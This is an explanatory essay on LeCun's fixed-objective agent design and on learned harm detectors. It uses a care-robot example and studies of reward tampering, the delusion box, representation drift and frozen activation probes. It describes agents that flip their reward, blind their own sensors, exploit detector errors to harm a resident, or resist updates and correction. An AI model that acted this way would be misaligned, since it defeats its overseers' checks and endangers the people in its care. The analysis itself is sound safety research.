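# Learned harm detectors inside a fixed objective: whether a powerful planner will fool them

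## How an agent with a fixed objective is built

An agent that plans needs some measure of which outcomes are better than others. Some proposed AI designs put that measure in a separate part, called a fixed objective module, which no learning process may change, while the parts that perceive and predict the world go on learning. The appeal is that an agent can't drift into bad goals if nothing can alter its goals. But to apply a rule like "avoid harm to humans", the agent has to detect when a human is being harmed, and no sensor measures that. A trained model has to infer it from camera images, sounds and other inputs, and trained models make mistakes. The agent searches for the plan that scores best, so the question is whether a powerful search will find harmful plans that the model scores as harmless, and how much fixing the objective helps if it does.

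### LeCun's architecture

The best-known design of this kind comes from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent made of separate modules, most of them trainable. He expected that getting the whole system to work would take many years.

Perception starts with an encoder, a learned network that turns sensor data into a list of numbers describing the state of the world, called a latent representation. The world model, also a learned network, takes a state and an imagined action and predicts the state that would follow. It predicts in the same kind of numbers rather than in pixels, so it can ignore irrelevant details. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate the other cars but not the position of every leaf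 on the roadside trees.

The actor is the planner in this design. It proposes sequences of actions and searches for the one with the lowest predicted cost. A cost module with two parts computes the costs. The first part, the intrinsic cost, is LeCun's version of the fixed objective module. It takes in a state and outputs a single number, which he describes as the agent's discomfort. The second part, the critic, is a trainable module that predicts future values of the intrinsic cost, so the agent can judge a state without simulating everything that might follow.

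The critic learns from a short-term memory that stores each state with its time and intrinsic cost. It retrieves an old state, predicts the intrinsic cost at some later time, and adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared difference between the prediction and the stored value. Everything it learns about good and bad therefore comes from the intrinsic cost. If the intrinsic cost of a harmful state is low, the critic learns to predict a low cost too.

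LeCun adds a configurator, which sets up the other modules for the task at hand, and he calls it the most mysterious part of his proposal.

### One planning cycle

In LeCun's scheme, a care home robot that has to bring a resident her medicine would go through the following steps before and after each movement.

1. Encode. The encoder turns the current sensor data x into a state, s[0] = Enc(x).
2. Propose. The actor drafts a sequence of actions, a[0], a[1] and so on: down the corridor, left at the kitchen, through the door.
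3. Predict. The world model runs the draft forward with s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]), feeding each predicted state into the next prediction. The wheels haven't turned yet.
4. Score. The cost module gives every predicted state a cost, and the sum F = C(s[1]) + … + C(s[T]) is the cost of the plan.
5. Revise. The actor changes the sequence to bring F down, and the loop of predicting, scoring and revising runs again until the cost stops falling.
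6. Act. The robot carries out the first action, or the first few, and then starts over from fresh sensor data.

The actor searches for a better plan in the revising step. LeCun assumes that every module is differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a slight change in a module's input would change its output. Combining these calculations backward through the cost module and the world model shows which small change to each planned action would lower the total cost, and the actor makes those changes. This method is less useful when the choice is discrete, such as left or right at a fork, and there the actor would use tree search, dynamic programming or some other method that tries alternatives.

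Control engineers have used a version of this loop for decades under the name model-predictive control. What LeCun changes, by his own account, is that learning supplies the world model and the cost function. (The cost function as a whole, that is, since it includes the critic. The intrinsic part stays fixed.)

The world is only partly predictable, so the world model may have to produce several possible futures for one plan. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a set of lecture slides from March, allows the planner to optimize for either the average or the worst of these futures. The worst case here means the worst future that the world model predicts, as scored by the agent's cost module. This limit applies even where planning for the worst case sounds like the obvious choice, as with a robot around frail people.

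### Why the intrinsic cost may not learn

The total cost of a state is the sum of the two parts, C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), where IC is the intrinsic cost and TC the critic. The intrinsic cost is itself a weighted sum of separate terms:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

Each term gives the agent one drive. For a robot, LeCun lists equivalents of pain, hunger and instinctive fear, which respond to things like excessive force on the body, dangerous heat, chemicals or electricity, high power consumption and a low battery. He adds drives that would push the agent to learn, such as curiosity, or a cost that a legged robot can reduce only by standing up and walking. His social drives would make the agent seek human company, find praise rewarding, and find the pain of humans unpleasant, which he compares to empathy in social animals. The Meta AI post from four months earlier gives two examples,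 damage to the agent and violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints.

LeCun says the intrinsic cost must be immutable, closed to learning and to outside modification, to prevent "behavioral collapse" or "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He doesn't explain how learning would cause this, but one plausible mechanism follows from the agent's goal of keeping its average discomfort low. If learning could change the module that computes discomfort, the easiest way to lower it might be to make the module less sensitive. A robot that had learned not to register human pain could then hurt people without its discomfort rising.

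The configurator sets the weights u₁ to uₖ, so it can remove a term's influence on the plan by setting its weight to zero, even if nobody can alter the term itself. LeCun recognizes this danger and suggests limiting the configurator to simple reweighting of the intrinsic terms, since anything more elaborate could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". He wrote little else about guardrails in 2022. As *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* points out, the proposal doesn't specify what those cost terms are or how the configurator would learn to adjust them.

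LeCun compares several ways of specifying an agent's behavior and thinks that giving it an objective is better than programming its behavior directly. A programmed routine breaks when conditions change, whereas an agent with an objective can look for another way to satisfy it. He says this is also less work, since the engineer "merely" has to design an objective. That seems right for a drive like standing up, but for "find human pain unpleasant", designing the objective is most of the difficulty.

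### Guardrails, from 2024 to AMI Labs

LeCun has since moved the safety terms from an aside to the front of his case. His 2024 slides divide the objective into a task objective, which measures how far the agent is from its goal, and guardrail objectives, which are "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The planner applies the guardrails to every state along the predicted path, and a hierarchical planner applies them at every level, from "get to Paris" down to "hail a taxi". LeCun concludes that such guardrails can make a system "safe by construction". In a Paris talk that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes in part, he contrasts systems that are controllable and safe by design with language models, whose safety comes from fine-tuning (extra training after the main training run). Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compared the remaining risk to that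 of airplanes, which careful engineering and regulation keep low.

The contrast with fine-tuning is partly justified. A language model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests can often be prompted into answering them, because the refusal is one more learned response to text. In LeCun's planner, a guardrail term enters the score of every candidate plan, regardless of what a user types. But this applies only to planned actions. The 2022 design also has a fast, reactive mode, in which a trained policy goes straight from the perceived state to an action without using the world model or the cost module. The policy learns by imitating the results of past planning, so the guardrails shape it indirectly, but they don't score its actions before the robot performs them. An engineer could add such a check, though it would make this mode somewhat slower.

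LeCun put it more bluntly in an exchange with Geoffrey Hinton, who had warned that humans are finished unless AI systems have something like maternal instincts. Crest Africa reported that LeCun called this a simplified version of his own proposal, which is to hardwire AI systems so that they can only act to complete the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. The guardrails would include submission to humans and empathy, along with simpler ones like "don't run people over".

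LeCun now has a company where he can try this. He left Meta in late 2025 and is executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), a Paris-based startup that raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). AMI Labs says on its website that it aims to build AI systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and "are controllable and safe". Its world models are meant to let an agent predict the consequences of its actions and plan towards a task "subject to safety guardrails". The company intends them for industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and health care. The website's description includes no specific guardrail and no method for computing one.

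LeCun spoke about this again in Seoul on 12 October 2026, after cyberattacks involving AI agents had hit South Korean financial firms. According to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型*, 2026), he blamed the attacks on companies with too little security expertise and on flaws in the sandboxes meant to contain the software. He acknowledged that people can jailbreak today's language models and that fine-tuning alone will hardly constrain them. Future objective-driven systems, he said, should be able to assess safety constraints before they act. He said this isn't simple but that engineering can solve it.

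Perhaps it can. How hard the engineering is depends on the constraint, though, and LeCun's own examples range from the trivial to the unsolved.

### Reading a battery and recognizing harm

Take the low-battery drive. A gauge measures the charge and reports it as a fraction between 0 and 1, and the entire cost term fits on one line:

`battery_cost = max(0, 0.2 - charge)`

The cost is zero while the battery is above 20 percent and rises as the battery drains below that. Anyone can read this formula and see what it does in every case. It needs no training data, and its meaning does not change over time. The planner scores imagined futures, so it applies the formula to the charge that the world model predicts. A few minutes later the gauge shows the true charge, and the prediction error is the difference between the two numbers.

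The corresponding line for "a human is being harmed" is hard to write. The input is a camera image made up of a few million brightness values, and no single value indicates harm. A person lying on the floor may be asleep, exercising or having a stroke. A needle going into an arm is routine when a nurse holds it. Harm also looks different from room to room and from angle to angle, and some harms, such as the wrong pill in a cup, are barely visible.

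Engineers can write code for parts of the concept of harm. A limit on contact force, similar to the force-overload drive on LeCun's list, would detect the robot's arm striking somebody. It would miss the robot giving a resident the wrong pill, or a resident tripping over its charging cable. It would also be triggered when the robot helps a heavy man out of his chair, and raising the limit to prevent this would make it miss some blows. Even "don't run people over" requires a way to detect where people are, in addition to measuring distance and speed.

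In such cases engineers train a model. They collect recordings, have people mark which ones show harm, and adjust a network until its output matches the marks. The result is a learned concept detector, a trained model whose output indicates how far a concept is present in its input. Here the concept is harm to a human, and the harm detector's output h runs from 0 for no harm to 1 for certain harm. In LeCun's architecture, the planner scores futures that haven't happened, which exist only as the world model's predicted representations. The detector would therefore usually have to estimate harm from the numbers in those representations instead of from an image. What the numbers represent can also change as the encoder keeps learning, which is a separate problem for a module that must stay fixed.

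The robot also has no instrument that measures the true value when the detector outputs 0.1 for a scene, so any error goes undetected until someone notices an injury, such as a bruise.

LeCun's writings leave room for a learned harm detector inside a fixed objective but don't fully connect the pieces. To set goals for the agent, he proposes training a network to measure how far the world is from satisfying a condition such as "is the nut set on the screw?" "Is somebody hurt?" is the same type of condition, only much harder. But he puts these trained measurements in the critic, which can learn, and lists discomfort at human pain under the intrinsic cost module, which is fixed. The natural way to have both is to train the harm detector first and then freeze it, though he doesn't say whether he intends this. Steven Byrnes criticizes the intrinsic cost module in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous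 Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun's 2024 slides list learning cost modules among the problems still to solve, along with planning with inaccurate world models, with a note about preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space.

### The care robot's choice

Some numbers help to show what depends on the detector. Suppose the care robot's fixed objective is

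C = delay + 10h

where delay is the number of minutes by which the medicine is late and h is the highest output of the harm detector at any point along the predicted route. (To keep things simple, this scores a whole plan at once instead of adding up a cost for every state.) Nobody can change the formula. The weight of 10 means that certain harm counts as much as ten minutes of delay, which is a shockingly low price for hurting somebody, but it keeps the sums short.

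A resident with a walking frame is standing in a narrow doorway. The robot can take the long way round, or it can push past her, which will make her fall.

| Plan | Delay | h | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long way round | 3 | 0.02 | 3.2 |
| Push past, detector correct | 1 | 0.95 | 10.5 |
| Push past, break-even | 1 | 0.22 | 3.2 |
| Push past, detector badly wrong | 1 | 0.10 | 2.0 |

With a detector that works, the robot goes round, because that plan scores much higher than the shortcut. The robot takes the shortcut only if the detector reads below 0.22 for a plan that knocks a woman over. The correct reading is 0.95, so this would have to be a large false negative, a case in which the detector doesn't report harm that is there.

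Putting a heavier weight on harm helps, because the detector then has to make a more extreme mistake before the robot chooses the shortcut. The robot takes the shortcut when the shortcut's reading is below the safe plan's reading plus the minutes saved divided by the weight, which here is 0.02 + 2/10 = 0.22. At a weight of 100 this threshold drops to 0.04, and at 1,000 to 0.022. But no weight pushes it below 0.02, the reading for the safe plan, so if the detector gives the fall in the doorway 0.01, the robot pushes past whatever the weight. Heavy weights also cause needless delays. At 1,000, the robot would take a detour of up to ten minutes to avoid a meaningless rise in the reading from 0.02 to 0.03, and the medicine would arrive late.

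Replacing the penalty with a hard limit has much the same result. If the robot must discard every plan with h above 0.1, it discards the shortcut when h is 0.95 and accepts it when h is 0.09. Even if the formula or the limit never changes, what the robot does to the woman in the doorway still depends on one learned number.

That number is likely to be wrong for an adversarial input, which is one that a search selected because a model misjudges it. For the care robot, this would be a way of pushing past at an odd angle or speed that beats all the other plans because the detector outputs 0.05 for it.

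An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the data a model was trained on. If the harm detector was trained only on recordings of people in ordinary clothes, a recording of a resident wrapped in a foil rescue blanket would be out of distribution.

The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. The woman in the foil blanket can appear in the corridor without any search having put her there, and the detector may still classify her correctly. Conversely, a search may select a scene that looks ordinary to a person and differs from the training recordings only in details nobody would think to check.

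## What an immutable objective protects and what it leaves open

Locking the objective module prevents only one of the four ways it can approve a plan that injures somebody.

| What goes wrong | Example in the care home | Does the lock help? |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering: something changes the module's code or weights | A faulty update cuts the weight on h from 10 to 1 | Yes |
| Corrupted input: the sensor data don't show the real scene | A photograph of an empty corridor covers the camera lens | No |
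| Representation drift: further training changes what the encoder's numbers stand for | Numbers that used to describe a fall now describe an empty corridor | No |
| Detector error: the detector misjudges an accurate description | The camera and the world model capture the fall correctly, and h is still 0.1 | No |

In the last three rows, the formula is still exactly what the designers wrote.

### Tampering with the module

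LeCun's rule prevents learning and outside modification from changing the intrinsic cost. This protection is useful because an agent that maximizes the reward it receives can gain by changing how the reward is calculated. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this in a small grid world. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and two numbers, each +1 or −1, determine its reward for each kind of object. The designers want diamonds, but the numbers initially reward rocks. Visiting the user's square corrects them, but the agent can also flip the numbers by standing on them. The best policy for maximizing received reward is to set both to +1 and then collect both rocks and diamonds.

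Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2007 that an agent should evaluate simulated futures with its current reward function, even if that function would have changed by then. An agent that plans this way has no incentive to flip the numbers. LeCun's planner works in much the same way, scoring every imagined state with the cost module as it stands at planning time. If a plan disabled the harm detector and then pushed the woman over, the current detector would still score the fall.

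This argument covers the intrinsic cost but not the critic. If a fault makes the intrinsic cost module output zero for an afternoon, the critic learns from that afternoon's records to predict low costs for the situations that preceded the fault, and the planner starts to favor them. An engineer would have to find and delete those records.

The protection on the objective can also fail. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defenses. In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Steven Byrnes's criticism of LeCun, Roman Leventov agrees that "all bets are off" once a robot can tamper with itself. (H-JEPA is another name for LeCun's architecture.) One commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that the robot could leave the module unopened and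 wrap it in another one that alters the output.

An immutable objective also preserves mistakes. In the grid world, how a Schmidhuber-style agent responds to correction depends on how it plans for its own future. If it takes into account that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has by then, it has a reason to protect the present one, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though the present function will govern all its later actions, it neither avoids the user nor changes the reward numbers, and it ends up gathering diamonds. LeCun's planner, which optimizes a whole action sequence under one cost, seems closer to this more correctable design. But if the designers can't change the module either, it doesn't matter whether the agent would allow correction, and a detector that gives falls a reading of 0.1 will keep doing so.

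### The delusion box

An agent can corrupt the module's input without any access to the module. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a delusion box, a device that an agent can place between itself and the world. In Hibbard's restatement (*Model-based Utility Functions*, 2011), the box is a function d that turns the environment's observation oₑ into o = d(oₑ), which the agent receives. The agent chooses d as part of its action. If its reward arrives with its observations, it can choose a d that always shows the maximum reward of 1.

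Let p be the agent's probability that a working box exists, and let r, which is less than 1, be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most rp + (1 − p), assuming full reward if there is no box. So using the box is certain to be better once p > rp + (1 − p), or p > 1/(2 − r). For an agent that expects 0.8 from honest work, the threshold is about 0.83, and it can raise p past that by exploring its surroundings. Hibbard notes that these arguments aren't complete proofs. Ring and Orseau made similar arguments for agents that pursue a goal and agents that try to predict their next observation, but found that agents that seek only knowledge were an exception.

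Making the reward calculation immutable would change none of this. The calculation would work as designed, on false observations.

Hibbard replied that utility should depend on the agent's model of the world instead of on its observations. The agent infers a model of the environment from everything it has seen and done, then computes utility from the state of that model. Hibbard calls this a model-based utility function. He gives the example of his dogs, who are out of sight but who he believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about their well-being, and fooling his own eyes would do nothing for them, so he has no reason to do it. He would also act to avoid a delusion that kept him from knowing how they were. He supports the idea with two worked examples, not a general proof.

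*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalizes the same contrast. An agent whose utility depends only on the inner state of the world, which excludes any delusion, has no incentive to delude itself, whereas an agent whose utility is its reward signal gets maximum utility in any state where a delusion fixes that signal at 1. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that an agent with a model-based utility might still experiment with the delusion box to learn how it works.

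Everitt and colleagues distinguish reward function tampering, which is improper influence on the function that computes reward, from input tampering, which is improper influence on the information that function receives. Some influence on the input is harmless, such as an agent turning its head. It becomes tampering when the agent changes how its observations relate to the relevant facts in a way the designers did not intend. In their second grid world, the agent can see only four squares at a time and can stick fake pictures of diamonds over its own view. Their standard agent fills all four squares with fakes and then walks to the goal area.

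The care robot could do something similar by putting the photograph over its lens, which we can assume takes half a minute. If the objective scores the camera image, covering the lens and pushing past the woman incurs a penalty of 1.5 for the delay and 0.2 for the picture of the empty corridor. The total of 1.7 is lower than the 3.2 for the long way round. If the objective instead scores the predicted state of the corridor, that state still includes the woman falling, so the penalty is 1.5 + 9.5 = 11, half a point more than for pushing past with the lens uncovered. The photograph only adds delay, so a planner that scores predicted states has no reason to use a delusion box.

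Whether LeCun's planner scores the world in this sense depends on how the world model learns. In his design, it learns by comparing its predictions with what the encoder produces from the next sensor data. With a photograph over the lens, the encoder produces the representation of an empty corridor. A world model trained on such episodes could predict that covering the lens leads to an empty corridor, which would give the planner a motive to use the delusion box again, even with the objective module unchanged. To avoid this, the model needs to keep track of the woman while the camera can't see her. Everitt and colleagues point out that training would encourage this when later observations can reveal the truth. If the robot sometimes takes the photograph down and finds her on the floor, the model must retain information about her to predict that image. The short-term memory in LeCun's design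 could hold this information, but training the model only to predict the next moment does less to encourage its use.

Inputs can also go wrong when the robot has no motive to corrupt them. A resident may hang a cardigan over the camera, or a dirty lens may hide a walking frame. A robot that plans over predicted states won't seek out such situations, but its view can still be obscured.

### An accurate state and a wrong reading

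Even if the sensors work, the world model is right, and the robot has no motive to deceive itself, the detector still has to turn the predicted state into a number. Everitt and colleagues say that scoring the agent's internal description of the world solves input tampering only if the reward function can interpret that description accurately. Otherwise the agent may score well by entering states that the function misinterprets. The care robot does this, without tampering with anything, when it takes the shortcut that the detector scores at 0.1. A strong planner is likely to find such errors because it compares so many plans.

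Hibbard saw part of this difficulty. The designer must write the utility function before the agent learns its model, so the function can only contain specifications, such as text descriptions or pictures of a person, which the agent later matches to structures in the model. He acknowledges that a specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. But a specification that matches the wrong structure seems worse, since the agent would act on it. For example, if the specification of "injured" matched the model's structure for "lying down", the robot would leave a standing woman with a broken wrist unaided.

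Labeling the examples is also harder when the detector reads a learned representation. In a comment under his post, Byrnes noted that the latent variables may also reflect which aspect of a scene the AI is attending to. If somebody is physically comfortable but distressed, the correct label might depend on which of the two the AI is attending to. People can label a video clip by watching it, but nobody can tell by looking at a few thousand numbers whether they represent comfort or distress.

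### How a frozen detector loses its meaning

In the same comment, Byrnes asked how an immutable module could work if its inputs keep changing as the encoder learns. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one predictive model could represent 90 percent confidence that the world is in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), and another could represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function that takes these numbers as input would encourage opposite behavior under the two models, even though the world is the same. They note that further training of the predictive model is enough to cause such a change.

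A small harm detector shows how this could happen gradually. Suppose that the latent representation z has only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and that the designers have frozen the readout

h = σ(4z₁ − 2), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The readout depends only on z₁, because harm lay along that axis when the designers trained it. The woman falling in the doorway is at z = (1, 0), so h = σ(2) = 0.88. The empty corridor on the long way round is at (0, −1), so h = σ(−2) = 0.12. The robot then keeps learning, and the encoder's latent space rotates by 90 degrees.

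| Scene | z before | h before | z after | h after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman falling in the doorway | (1, 0) | 0.88 | (0, 1) | 0.12 |
| Empty corridor | (0, −1) | 0.12 | (1, 0) | 0.88 |

Before the rotation, pushing past the woman has a total cost of 1 + 8.8 = 9.8, and the long way round has a total cost of 3 + 1.2 = 4.2. Afterward, the totals are 2.2 and 11.8, so the robot pushes past her and avoids the empty corridor.

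The training loss gives no warning. Let R be the rotation. If the encoder becomes Enc′(x) = R·Enc(x), the predictor can compensate by undoing the rotation, making its old prediction and rotating the result, so that Pred′(z, a) = R·Pred(R⁻¹z, a). The new prediction error for the next observation x′ is

‖Pred′(Enc′(x), a) − Enc′(x′)‖² = ‖R·(Pred(Enc(x), a) − Enc(x′))‖² = ‖Pred(Enc(x), a) − Enc(x′)‖².

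The last step holds because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. If the world model predicted (0.9, 0.1) and the true representation was (1, 0), the squared error was 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. After the rotation, the prediction is (−0.1, 0.9), the true representation is (0, 1), and the error is still 0.02. The world model predicts exactly as well as before, so an engineer who watches only the loss will see nothing unusual. Real training losses have further terms, some of which depend on the choice of axes, but none can be expected to keep harm on the first axis unless somebody adds one for that purpose.

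Training rarely rotates a representation by 90 degrees at once, but in this example a smaller rotation is enough to change the robot's choice. At 30 degrees, h is 0.81 for the fall and 0.50 for the corridor, and the robot still takes the long way. A little past 35 degrees, it no longer does.

Drift could also give the agent a reason to resist learning. Everitt and colleagues find that an agent with a fixed reward function may gain by preserving its predictive model if it takes account of how its future self will act, since a changed model would make its later actions serve a different objective. So a robot with a frozen readout might avoid experiences or updates that would improve its world model. Updating the reward function whenever the model changes could also preserve the objective, but an immutable module rules this out. An agent that plans as though it will always use its present predictive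 model doesn't have this incentive, though drift can still occur.

### Frozen probes in updated language models

Researchers have tested versions of this with language models, using a probe as the frozen detector. A probe is a small classifier that classifies text from a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing the text. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers usually measure a probe's quality by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

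In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two language models, froze the probes, updated the models and tested the probes again. Some probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations or personal information, and others distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan tested the probes at six depths in the network and across twelve kinds of update, for 2,520 measurements. When the weights were stored at lower precision (quantization), the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in fewer than 4 percent of cases. After fine-tuning with small add-on weight updates, it fell that much in 43 to 54 percent of cases, and in about one case in seven it dropped below 0.70, Duan's threshold for unusable. Personal-information probes were the most fragile, with large drops in 57 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for harmful-request probes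 and 8 percent for those separating unsafe requests from safe lookalikes.

In a sample of 42 cases, new probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost performance, so the signal was usually still there. It had moved away from the direction the frozen probe used, as in the rotation example. Duan also found that the failures could be detected only by measuring the probes again.

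*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from a larger change. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other had been fine-tuned on 800,000 samples prepared with a stronger reasoning model. The test prompts included pairs such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", so that alarming words alone wouldn't reveal which requests were unsafe. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by no more than 0.03. On a second set of prompts, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.015 to a gain of 0.053.

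A rotation of 35 degrees brings the two-number robot close to pushing a woman over, but it hardly affected these probes. The number of dimensions is probably a large part of the reason. A probe responds only to movement along its own weight vector. In two dimensions, a direction that turns away from harm has to turn toward something else that matters. These models have 3,584 to 5,120 dimensions, so a direction can turn partly into dimensions that don't affect the probe. If rotation were the only cause of loss and the two classes formed equal round clouds, the probes should have kept 82 to 86 percent of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts in the reasoning models, but they kept 88 to 98 percent. Tsatsos concludes that the angle is a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

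The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Tsatsos used the training prompts to select the best layer for each probe, while Duan measured six fixed depths and found large drops mainly in particular combinations of probe and layer. A designer who chose the layer well might therefore see little loss on average, but a particular detector could still suffer a large drop after a particular update.

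AUC can also miss errors that matter to a planner, because it depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the care robot's formula uses their size. Suppose that an update lowers the reading for the fall from 0.95 to 0.15 and leaves the reading for the corridor at 0.02. The detector still ranks the two correctly and its AUC is still perfect, but the formula now gives 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 for pushing past, less than the 3.2 for the long way, so the robot pushes past and the woman falls. Tsatsos's data show signs of such shifts. On prompts that sound harmful but are benign, the original probes raised false alarms 29 to 42 percent of the time at their default threshold, and 38 to 68 percent of the time when applied to the reasoning models. Here the probes erred on the side of caution, but another shift could make them miss harm.

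A third kind of change affects both what the model represents and where it represents it. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, studied a method of giving a model new beliefs by training it on invented documents. They fitted truth probes to the original models. After the training, the probes' AUC for telling real things from fictional ones fell from 84 to 65 (on a scale of 100) in Qwen3-14B, but only from 84 to 82 in the larger Llama-3.3-70B. The smaller model also became confused about the facts, giving the fictional Tyrell Corporation a 53 percent chance of being real, up from 3 percent. Part of the probes' decline may therefore reflect a change in the model's beliefs, which realigning the readout would not repair. If a care robot's world model came to predict that falls don't injure frail people, even a perfect harm detector would classify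 a fall as harmless.

Nobody in these studies searched for inputs that fooled the probes, and the models processed text rather than physical settings such as corridors. The results concern the drift that ordinary updates cause, which would affect a fixed objective module even without a powerful planner.

### Freezing, retraining or slowing down

A designer who wants a learned harm detector inside a fixed objective has three basic options.

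**Freezing the detector and the encoder it reads** preserves the detector's meaning, because the same image always produces the same numbers and the same h. But the detector goes stale. If a new kind of patient hoist comes on the market a year after training, the frozen encoder may represent it as a bed or a crane. And if the planner's world model keeps learning with its own encoder, its predictions are in numbers that the frozen detector can't read. The designer must then freeze the world model as well, which gives up much of the point of LeCun's design, or run a second, frozen world model alongside the learning one, or translate between the two representations. Animals may do something similar, with innate perception that stays separate from what they learn.

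Translation works better than one might expect. Duan fed the same texts to the original and the updated model and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, without any new labels about harm. In a targeted test of 216 cases, the map repaired all 111 that needed it. Scrambled versions of the map made things worse, so the repair wasn't a trivial effect of fitting. The drawback is that although the objective module can't change, the learned map that supplies its input does, and an error in that map is as dangerous as an error in the frozen detector. Such errors would be most likely on scenes unlike those used to fit the map.

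Freezing only the readout is easy, and it is arguably the most literal reading of an immutable cost module that takes its input from a learning encoder. But as the encoder learns, the readout's meaning drifts even though its weights stay the same, and the designer doesn't know by how much without testing.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) makes a readout less sensitive to drift by describing each input by its angles to a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors, instead of by the model's raw numbers. If the whole latent space rotates, these angles stay the same, so h in the care robot example wouldn't change. The engineer only has to run the anchors through the new encoder after each update. Bakker and Louizos report that probes of this kind hold up better than standard ones when a model is updated, and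 that they can even carry over to a different model. On one safety dataset, a probe that scored 94.9 (AUC times 100) on its own model averaged 86.4 on others. On another, the score went from 87.5 to 83.6. But the transfer sometimes failed even where the target model still held the information. The angles also change if training alters how the model groups scenes together.

Duan's results suggest that retraining the detector restores most of its performance, and retraining can also teach it about new hoists and foil blankets. But it makes the objective trainable, which LeCun's rule was meant to prevent. Somebody has to supply new labels, and the robot's behavior affects what they see. If it knocks a resident over where nobody is watching and she can't say how it happened, the incident may enter the training set as an unexplained bruise or not at all. Over time, the detector could learn to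 overlook exactly the harms that the robot conceals, intentionally or not.

Everitt and colleagues discuss ways to let an objective learn without letting the agent influence what it learns. In one of them, the agent optimizes the reward function that the users would have arrived at if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. The robot would then use the detector that the staff would have trained if it had just stood by the nurses' station, so hiding a fall wouldn't help it. This requires the agent to predict what would have happened under the safe policy, which may take a lot of computation, and the agent may ignore a real correction if the staff wouldn't have made it under that policy.

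In the comments on the original post, Leventov answers Byrnes's question by describing mutability as a spectrum rather than a choice between fixed and trainable. He sees even an "immutable" module as one that learns very slowly under human governance, because it changes when engineers replace it with a better version. Designers could slow down other parts too. If the world model learned slowly enough, the critic, the interpretability tools and people's own understanding of the system could keep pace with changes in its representations. He suggests that the higher levels of the world model might have to stay nearly constant within a version, and that even a new version every six months could be too fast. He considers five years the shortest realistic interval for people to adjust to an unfamiliar kind of mind.

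Leventov is right that the choice isn't binary, and his view fits how engineers would probably run such a robot, with periodic releases and tests between them. In his longer reply he also proposes an "Altruism Controller", which tracks how much the social and self-interested terms contribute to the cost in different contexts and triggers replanning when the balance looks unusual. It could also catch some drift, since in the rotation example the harm term would suddenly stop contributing at occupied doorways. He concedes that the controller could fail too.

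Slower learning delays drift but doesn't stop it. If the care robot's latent space turned by one degree a week, its choice at the doorway would flip in the 36th week. At a tenth of that speed, it would flip after almost seven years. The extra time helps only if somebody uses it to run recordings of known falls through the current encoder and check that h is still high. Small updates aren't necessarily safe, since the fine-tuning that damaged Duan's probes consisted of compact add-ons to the original weights. A world model that barely changes for five years will also spend most of that time predicting the behavior of residents, furniture and equipment that are no longer there.

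## Why search tends to find a detector's mistakes

A harm detector that misses one fall in ten thousand would pass most tests. It becomes dangerous when a planner compares thousands of ways through a doorway and carries out the one it rates best, because the planner rates a route with an undetected fall as if it were safe. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made this argument against LeCun's design in 2023 and has since extended it to most agents that plan or learn from rewards.

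### Byrnes's argument

LeCun's paper has only a few phrases about social drives, so in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* Byrnes had to guess how an engineer might build them. In his version, a robot moves about at random while its camera records. Human workers then rate the video frames from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are feeling joy, whether the robot has human company, whether somebody is praising it, and whether somebody is in pain. Engineers combine the ratings in a weighted average, with a negative weight for pain and positive weights for the rest. They train a network, which Byrnes calls the Prosociality Score Model, to predict this score for any frame, then freeze it and put it inside the intrinsic cost module. Byrnes says LeCun may have had something else in mind.

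The design then has to generalize beyond its training data in two places. The frozen score model learned from rated frames but has to judge whatever the robot perceives later, and the critic learned from past costs but has to predict the costs of plans the robot has never tried.

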